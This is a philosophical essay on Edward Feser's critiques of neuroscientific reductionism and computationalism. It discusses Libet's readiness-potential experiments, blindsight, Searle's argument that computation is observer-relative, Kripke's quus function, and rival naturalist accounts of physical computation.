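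Figdor's cases make the charge of senselessness look too strong. A researcher can say exactly what it takes for a neuron to "expect" a reward, and can be wrong about it. Humphries, who thinks Bennett and Hacker win their argument with Searle, says their most serious opponent is W. V. Quine, who denied that questions of meaning can be neatly separated from questions of fact. But a new use of a word does not carry all the old implications. A neuron that "expects" juice in the modeller's sense isn't looking forward to it. So if somebody calls activity in the motor cortex a "decision" and then concludes that the brain decided before the person did, Bennett and Hacker are right to object, even if calling the activity a "decision" was harmless.

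### From correlation to identity

Feser complains that when neuroscientists find brain activity that goes with some mental process, a certain kind of materialist treats the identity of mind and brain as all but settled. The finding shows only that the two occur together. They might be identical, one might cause the other, or the brain activity might be necessary for the thought without being all there is to it. Similarly, every written instance of the word "soup" consists of marks shaped roughly like s, o, u and p, but nobody concludes that the word is nothing more than those marks, or that a chemist who analysed the ink would learn what it means.

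He adds that Aristotelians have long expected such correlations. Aquinas held that we never think without forming some image, such as a picture of a triangle or the sound of the word "triangle", and that images depend on bodily organs. Feser is therefore untroubled by reports of "mindreading" with brain scanners. If scientists can tell which images someone is having, they can make a good guess at the thoughts that usually go with them.

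If a Thomist and a materialist both predict that every thought has a neural correlate, finding one supports neither view over the other. Feser nonetheless claims that his own view is the one most clearly consistent with the evidence. Materialists also have evidence beyond correlation. Anaesthetics remove consciousness, and injuries to particular brain areas remove particular abilities, so many materialists think that the identity of mind and brain is the simplest explanation of the whole pattern. Feser rejects this appeal to simplicity on the ground that the main arguments for dualism are attempts at strict proof, not competing hypotheses. His reply is fair only if at least one of those proofs works, since otherwise simplicity is still a reason to prefer one view over the other.

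The meaning of the word "soup" is also easier to explain than the meaning of a thought. The marks mean soup because English speakers use them that way, and a materialist would naturally explain this by referring to the speakers and their brains. Feser has to show that brains could not account for the meaning of the speakers' own thoughts, and the example doesn't help him do that.

Feser also argues that the models of neuroscience, like those of physics, are abstractions, so the absence of decisions from a model of firing rates is no evidence that people don't make them. But this absence doesn't show that decisions are non-physical either, because a model can leave out physical things, as a street map leaves out the heights of buildings.

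### Libet's experiment

Libet asked his subjects to flex a wrist or wiggle a finger at any time within thirty seconds, without planning it, according to Ramelow's Thomist defence of free will. They watched a spot moving round a clock face and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Libet also recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that scalp electrodes detect before voluntary movements. On average, it began about 0.5 seconds before the movement and the reported urge came about 0.2 seconds before, so the brain activity started roughly 0.3 seconds before the reported urge.

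Libet thought people could still veto a movement once it was under way. Rosenberg says the work of Libet and others shows conclusively that conscious decisions never cause the actions we think they cause, but he grants that the experiments do not by themselves disprove free will. The biologist Jerry Coyne is less cautious. He says researchers in one brain-scanning experiment could predict which of two buttons a subject would press, and could do so at least seven seconds before the subject was aware of having chosen. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues published that experiment in 2008. Their predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

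Feser first objects that Rosenberg and Coyne assume the early activity is the total cause of the movement, when it might be only one of several causes. A muscle spasm also involves neural activity and movement but isn't an action, so no one can tell from the recordings alone which activity, if any, is a decision. This objection is enough to block the claim of "never", but Rosenberg could retreat to saying that the conscious urge did not *start* the process, and the objection gives no reason to reject that.

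The second objection is that an urge is the wrong thing to time. Following Bennett and Hacker, Feser notes that people feel an urge before they sneeze, and that a sneeze is a poor example of voluntary action. Bennett and Hacker say that if Libet were right, every voluntary act would be like a sneeze that one had chosen not to hold back. Most intentional acts have no such feeling before them. A man walking to the pub, for example, doesn't notice an urge before each step. Feser suspects that the instructions spoiled the experiment by making participants look for feelings that ordinary action does not involve. De Haan, in *Freeing the Will from Neurophilosophy*, likewise argues that Thomists can reject the account of voluntary action that the experimenters assumed in their tests.

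Third, Feser argues, following the physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis, that the subjects formed their intention much earlier, perhaps hours before, when they agreed to take part and to move when they felt like it. That seems right, and it makes the experiment a poor guide to choices like taking a job. But the earlier intention doesn't explain why a wrist moved at one moment rather than another, which is what Libet was measuring. A determinist will also say that the earlier intention had causes in the brain. Perhaps it did, but then Libet's 0.3 seconds add nothing to the case for determinism.

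The most important development since Feser's post has been a new account of the readiness potential. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), by Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene, starts from the fact that brain activity drifts up and down at random. Suppose someone with no reason to move at any particular time moves when this drift crosses a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before, so they always select stretches in which the activity was rising. The average will show a smooth climb even if no process in the brain had committed the person to moving when the climb began.

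To test the model, they sometimes interrupted Libet's task with a click and asked people to press a button as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to come when the activity was already drifting toward the threshold. On this account, people commit to moving late, much nearer the time that Libet's subjects reported. In *Slow ramping emerges from spontaneous fluctuations in spiking neural networks* (2024), Jake Gavenas and colleagues got similar slow climbs from simulated networks of neurons that received no outside signal to move.

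In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), the neuroscientist Uri Maoz and his colleagues asked subjects to choose between two charities. In some trials the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000 and the other nothing, while in others each stood to receive $500 whatever the subject chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was absent before the ones that mattered. This is good support for Feser's complaint about generalising from wrist-flexing.

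Schurger's model removes the reason for thinking that the brain had made the decision half a second before the movement, before the person felt anything. It doesn't make the will independent of the brain, because the model is entirely mechanical and crossing a threshold is also a neural event.

### Blindsight and introspection

People with damage to the primary visual cortex can lose sight in part of the visual field. Some of them say they see nothing there, but when pressed to guess, they can point to objects in the blind area or name their colour or shape far more often than they would by chance. Rosenberg infers that we can see without being conscious of what we see. Since introspection had led us to believe otherwise, he thinks it is "completely untrustworthy" about how the mind works.

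Feser answers that the blindsight finding itself relies on introspection. Researchers know that the patient has no visual experience in the blind area because he tells them so, and he can compare it with the sight he used to have. If his reports are worthless, researchers have no grounds for saying he has blindsight. This argument, which is close to the retorsion arguments in the book's second chapter, counts against the claim that introspection is completely unreliable. But introspection could still often be wrong, and a psychologist can consistently use some reports to correct others.

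Feser has an answer to that as well. Someone hit in the back by a stone may correctly say it felt like a baseball. He is mistaken only if he goes on to judge that a baseball hit him. Similarly, I can know by introspection that I'm having a certain experience, but not that all seeing requires experience. That is a theory, and if blindsight refutes it, introspection may still be reliable. The patient who says he is guessing isn't wrong either, since he has no evidence he can point to, even though information from his eyes is causing his answers. The defence succeeds by limiting introspection to how things feel and very little about why we act, which concedes a good part of what Rosenberg wanted to say.

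Feser's last argument is that abnormal cases have to be understood in light of normal ones. Dogs naturally have four legs even though some have three, and speech is connected with sound even though some deaf people read lips. Blindsight, he suggests, may depend on the patient's having once had normal sight. That is possible, but it is a guess about the brain that would have to be tested on people whose damage dates from birth. Injuries are also among the best evidence about how normal abilities work. After surgeons removed most of both hippocampi from the patient known as H.M., he could learn new skills but not remember having practised them, and psychologists learned from this that everyone's memory has separable parts.

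Researchers now disagree about whether blindsight is unconscious. In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients have faint, abnormal visual experience but are cautious about what counts as seeing, so they say "no" when asked if they saw anything. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied the same year that caution doesn't account for all the data. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had found that one patient was more sensitive to a stimulus when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it than when he had to say whether there was one. People with normal sight did not show this difference when tested near the limit of what they could see. Bennett and Hacker had already said that the cases are hard to describe, because the patients behave partly like blind people and partly like people who see.

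The dispute is awkward for Rosenberg whoever is right. If Phillips is right, blindsight is not an example of seeing without consciousness, and if Michel and Lau are right, the patients are accurate at least in reporting that they consciously see nothing. Phillips's view partly supports Rosenberg, since people who deny an experience they are having are poor witnesses to it. But on that view, the patients may just be using "see" more strictly than the experimenter does.

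### Persons and their parts

A reductionist could accept nearly everything so far. He could stop saying that the brain decides, stop relying on Libet's experiments, take introspection seriously, and still believe that a person is nothing more than a very complicated physical system. Bennett and Hacker even provide a model for this position. They say that only the whole clock keeps time and only the whole aeroplane flies, although both processes are wholly mechanical.

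Feser goes further than they do. They describe their work as clarifying concepts, and their complaint is about what it makes sense to say. Feser makes a claim about what happens in the world, that the whole person causes an action and that neural events and conscious feelings are only aspects of that person. According to Balderas Rosas, Hacker also has a theory of human nature, in which a human being is a substance, though he uses "person" for a moral and legal status. But Hacker ties our rational powers to the use of language, whereas Feser holds that the intellect has no bodily organ, even if it cannot normally work without one.

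Rules about words can't establish that the mind is irreducible. For that, Feser needs the priority of the organism over its parts, which a new mechanist can reject, and a reason to think that some human powers are more than bodily. At the end of the neurobabble section, in a passage that Johnson quotes from page 456, he writes that science presupposes "the reality and irreducibility of the conscious, thinking, embodied subject". The mistakes he finds in Rosenberg support the subject's reality, but for its irreducibility he relies in the 2011 post mainly on the nature of concepts. Any picture of a triangle shows one particular kind, perhaps a small one with equal sides, while the concept applies exactly to all triangles. He thinks nothing material could be universal or exact in that way. If he is right, reductionism is false however much neuroscientists discover. He could still be right about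 Libet even if this argument fails.

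## Is the brain a computer?

A reductionist who no longer says that the brain thinks may still say that it computes, and that a person's thinking is nothing more than this computation. This view, called computationalism, holds that the brain is literally a computer. Feser discusses it in section 5.5 of *Aristotle's Revenge* (pages 351 to 374), which is based on his paper *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (Nova et Vetera, spring 2016). He thinks Searle has an argument against computationalism that nobody who accepts the mechanical world picture can answer. But he also thinks computationalists are right about something, and that an Aristotelian can explain what it is.

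### Searle's argument

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) separates his title question from two others. He denies that the mind is a program, and he readily accepts that a computer could simulate the brain, since computers can also simulate the weather.

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition, on which a computing machine writes and erases 0s and 1s according to a table of instructions. Anyone who opens a laptop will find voltages, not 0s and 1s. Engineers treat the voltages as 0s and 1s, and they could have used gears or water pipes instead. So a thing is a computer only if its states count as symbols. But nothing is a symbol by its physics alone. An instrument can measure five volts, but it can't detect that five volts stands for "1", because that depends on someone taking it that way. Searle concludes that people assign computation to physical things rather than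 discover it in them. He says we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if someone used them that way.

This argument differs from Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a program's rules. In that argument, Searle granted that computers manipulate symbols but denied that this lets them understand what the symbols mean. Here he withdraws that concession, and the issue, as Feser puts it in the book, is whether even uninterpreted symbols can exist apart from human convention.

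Searle also says that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. This is the most famous part of the paper but the least important, because he concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall and says that his main point would still hold.

Dennett explains a clever process in terms of progressively simpler ones, but Searle argues that this doesn't remove the need for an interpreter. A machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, and it adds by flipping 0s and 1s, but even a flip counts as a change from 0 to 1 only if someone interprets it that way. With an ordinary computer, the user does the interpreting. In David Marr's theory of vision, the brain turns a flat image on the retina into a description of a three-dimensional scene, and Searle asks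 who reads the description. Marr's defenders can answer that nobody has to, because the description guides the hand through its causal effects. They then need to explain which causes make a process a computation.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus" for a puzzle about what people mean by their words. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. So 20 quus 30 is 50, just as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125.

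Kripke applied the idea to machines in unpublished lectures, which Jeff Buechner later expounded. In a 2012 blog post based on Buechner's account, Feser argues that nothing physical about a machine determines whether it is adding or "quadding". Suppose a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57, so all its answers fit both functions. Someone then enters 68 and 57, and it prints 5. Whether it is broken depends on which function it was supposed to compute, and saying that it would have printed 125 if it had been working properly already assumes that the function was addition. The programmer could tell us which function was intended, but that answer would come from the programmer's mind, not the machine.

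Readers of the post objected that an engineer could look inside the machine. Stablecross makes the same objection to the 2016 paper in *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*: "The programming is the wiring." A normal quadding machine needs a circuit that an adding machine lacks, one that checks whether either number is 57 or more and, if so, outputs 5. An engineer who finds no such circuit can predict that the machine will print 125 before anyone has tried it.

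This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we have only the machine's past outputs to go on. But an adding circuit with eight binary digits, which can represent the numbers from 0 to 255, produces 44 when given 200 and 100, because 300 is too big and the circuit drops 256. It could be an adding machine that fails on large sums, or a machine that correctly does arithmetic on a clock with 256 hours, and the wiring is the same either way. Similarly, if a part melts and the machine prints 5 when given 68 and 57, a physicist can trace every current and explain the 5 without calling it a mistake.

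The wiring doesn't settle what the voltages stand for either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes an example from Spencer and colleagues, a gate whose behaviour depends on the labels we give it:

| Inputs | Output | Reading +5 V as "true" | Reading 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 V, +5 V | +5 V | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| +5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false: false | false, true: true |
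| 0 V, +5 V | 0 V | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false: false | true, true: true |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. If we swap the labels throughout the eight-digit adder, it gives the sum plus one, so 2 and 3 make 6.

Feser is therefore wrong if he means that we can't use physics to predict what the machine will do next, but he is right that the wiring alone doesn't determine what its states stand for or which of its outputs are errors. When engineers build a machine, they decide both of these things, but nobody has done this for the brain.

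### Causes and functions

David Chalmers gave the best-known reply to the example of the wall. According to Schweizer's *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes* (2012), Chalmers requires each state of a computing system to lead to the next by reliable causal regularities. The system must also be one that would have gone through the right states if it had received other inputs. The molecules in Searle's wall don't meet these conditions. A reader of Feser's blog made a similar point about a robot, whose behaviour depends on the voltages in its memory but not on the path of each atom there, whether or not anybody is watching.

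Schweizer objects that a person doing sums on paper is a model case of computing, even though one line of figures doesn't cause the next. He adds that no real device gives the right output for every possible input. A pocket calculator that takes six digits can't add a million to a million, and he thinks that how many inputs a device must get right depends on our purposes. The first objection has little force against a computationalist about the brain, who needs only the causal condition to be sufficient, which Schweizer himself accepts. The second shows that computing comes in degrees, but this doesn't make it observer-dependent, since being a mountain also comes in degrees and mountains exist whether or not anyone observes them.

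Searle can still reply that he never denied the patterns, only that having one amounts to computing. He allows that someone might find a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor on his computer. The dispute is then partly about the word "computation", which a neuroscientist could reasonably use in Chalmers's sense. But Chalmers's conditions don't determine what counts as an error, since a calculator with a melted part has a causal structure too.

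Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism with the *function* of processing its states according to a rule, where the rule depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. A digit, for example, can be a voltage or a bead on an abacus. A heart isn't a computer, because it has to move blood. A system miscomputes when it fails to perform its function. A calculator's function comes from its designers, while an animal's, according to Piccinini and Corey Maley, is a regular contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction. On this account, the brain could compute, and make mistakes, without anyone interpreting it.

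This is the strongest naturalist reply. It also avoids Searle's question about who reads the symbols, because Piccinini doesn't require the states to represent anything. Joe Dewhurst discusses Piccinini's account as one of several recent attempts to define computation without representation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Oron Shagrir says that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account. He defends a version of the semantic view instead, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. If Shagrir is right, naturalists have to explain representation before they can explain computation.

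Feser, following Buechner, replies that natural selection can't favour one of two programs that are equally good for survival. If our ancestors never dealt with numbers as high as 57, adders and quadders would have had equally many children. But the quadder's extra circuit takes energy to grow and run, so selection could have favoured brains without it. Even so, selection might favour an adding circuit without settling whether its behaviour beyond its range is a failure. A naturalist can say that in such cases there is no fact about which function the brain computes. This is easy to accept about the early stages of vision, but much harder to accept about my own thought that 68 and 57 make 125.

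Recent writers on physical computation have focused more on consciousness than on arithmetic. Alexander Lerchner, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), argues that symbolic computation needs a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. He reaches a conclusion much like Searle's without appealing to Aristotle. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that symbols assigned from outside exist only because someone interprets them, but defends a kind of computational structure that doesn't consist of such symbols.

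SelfAwarePatterns' *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises another proposal, that the brain computes, but in a way that mixes discrete and continuous processes and can't be separated from its tissue and energy supply. If so, nobody could run the same computation on water pipes. It would also be rather unlike what Turing defined, and calling it computation would give less support to the view that thinking is what computers do.

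### Preston's middle position

John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Searle has found something important but describes it badly. He argues that calculators literally compute, though not by their own nature. They compute only because their makers assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electrical state, and they do so whether or not anyone is observing them and whatever anyone now thinks of them. Preston compares this to money. There is an objective answer to whether a piece of paper is currency, but only because a central bank once gave it that status.

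Preston also rejects Searle's assumption that whatever doesn't belong to physics must depend on people. He argues that biological functions don't depend on people, even if they can't be reduced to physics. This helps Feser, who needs nature to have features that physicists don't describe and that nobody has assigned. But Preston doesn't conclude that brains compute as calculators do, because nobody has assigned 0s and 1s to neurons. He says that scientists who describe natural systems as computing are extending the concept because of useful similarities. He sees nothing wrong with this, but he thinks they shouldn't claim to have discovered that natural systems do the same thing as calculators.

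That seems the most sensible account of how the word works. It leaves open whether the similarities are deep enough for computation to explain thinking, as computationalists hoped.

### Feser's conclusion

Feser (2017), in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, says that anyone who thinks the brain, the genome or the universe is a kind of computer is an Aristotelian without realising it. Searle holds that the brain, considered in itself, processes no information. Feser thinks this goes too far, because computational descriptions pick out what Dennett calls "real patterns". In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser describes computational notions as "essentially a recapitulation of the Aristotelian notions of formal and final causality" (p. 351, quoted in Sandstad and Jansen). The information in a thing corresponds to its form, and the outcome an algorithm leads to corresponds to an end. Feser (2009)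 had already found something like the link between information and form in the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who wrote that the concept of information brings back Aristotle's union of matter and form.

Biologists say, for example, that the genome contains instructions and that cells sometimes copy it wrongly. A change of one letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, can cause sickle cell disease. A chemist can describe both versions of the gene without calling either one wrong. On Feser's reading, the changed version really is defective, because the gene has an end of its own, to contribute to the life of the organism. Alexander Pruss also compares DNA with software that has bugs, in *Programs, Bugs, DNA and a Design Argument*, but he uses the comparison to argue for an intelligent designer. Feser is wary of design arguments that treat organisms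 as artifacts.

His argument can take this form:

1. Unless nature contains formal and final causes, nothing in nature computes apart from someone's interpretation or use.
2. Some natural things, such as brains and genomes, do compute apart from anyone's interpretation or use.
3. Therefore, nature contains formal and final causes.

The argument is valid. Chalmers would reject the first premise because he thinks causal regularities are enough. Piccinini would reject it too, because he thinks ordinary biology can supply the functions that he agrees computing requires. Stablecross calls the choice between mechanism and Aristotle a false dilemma. Searle and Lerchner reject the second premise, as does Schweizer, who makes all computation relative to our purposes. Preston also rejects it if "compute" means what it means for calculators.

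Feser supports the second premise by citing the success of computational descriptions in science, but this evidence leaves his argument vulnerable. The success shows that brains and genomes contain real patterns, but Searle accepts that, and a pattern can be real without having a purpose. If such a pattern is enough for computing, the first premise is false. If computing also requires a standard of correctness, the first premise is more plausible, but the success of the descriptions no longer establishes the second. Feser can reply that biologists need the idea of a copying error and neuroscientists need the idea of a misperception. That reply has some force, but it brings back the dispute about biological function, and Piccinini can give the same examples. So if a Darwinian already thinks that selection explains functions, the argument from computation gives them little new reason to become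 an Aristotelian.

### Computing brains and thinking persons

If "computing" means knowingly following a rule, as when someone does long division on paper, then only a person can compute, and saying that the brain does so commits the mereological fallacy. But if it means what Chalmers or Piccinini means, a brain can compute without thinking, just as a stomach can digest without eating. One can therefore consistently say that the brain computes and only the person thinks. Feser can't accept, however, that the person's thinking is nothing more than the brain's computing.

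His reason is an argument by the philosopher James Ross, which Feser (2017) restates in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*. Ross argues that formal thinking, such as adding, is determinate and that no physical process is determinate, so no formal thinking is a physical process. This fits awkwardly with what Feser says about computation. In the 2012 post he considers the suggestion that a natural end makes the brain run the program for addition and not for quaddition. He rejects God as the brain's programmer, because then the meaning of our thoughts would be in God and not in us. But he says that an Aristotelian must take a natural end seriously, though a materialist can't appeal to one. If a natural end did settle which program the brain runs, a physical process would be determinate, and Ross's second premise would be false. Feser could answer that natural ends are never as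 exact as arithmetic. A heart is for pumping blood, but not for pumping any precise number of litres. But then natural ends wouldn't settle whether a brain is adding or quadding either, and he would have to base his case for natural computation on less exact functions.

Built computers are a simpler case for Feser because they are artifacts, like Tarzan's hammock, and get their purposes from the people who make and use them. A calculator adds because people designed it to add, and it malfunctions only by their standards. Feser therefore calls it a category mistake to think of the mind as a kind of computer, since a human being is a natural substance with ends of its own. His claim is about what a machine's operations are and does not limit the tasks a machine can perform. A computer could validly prove a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove, but on Feser's account the proof's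 symbols would still get their meaning from us.
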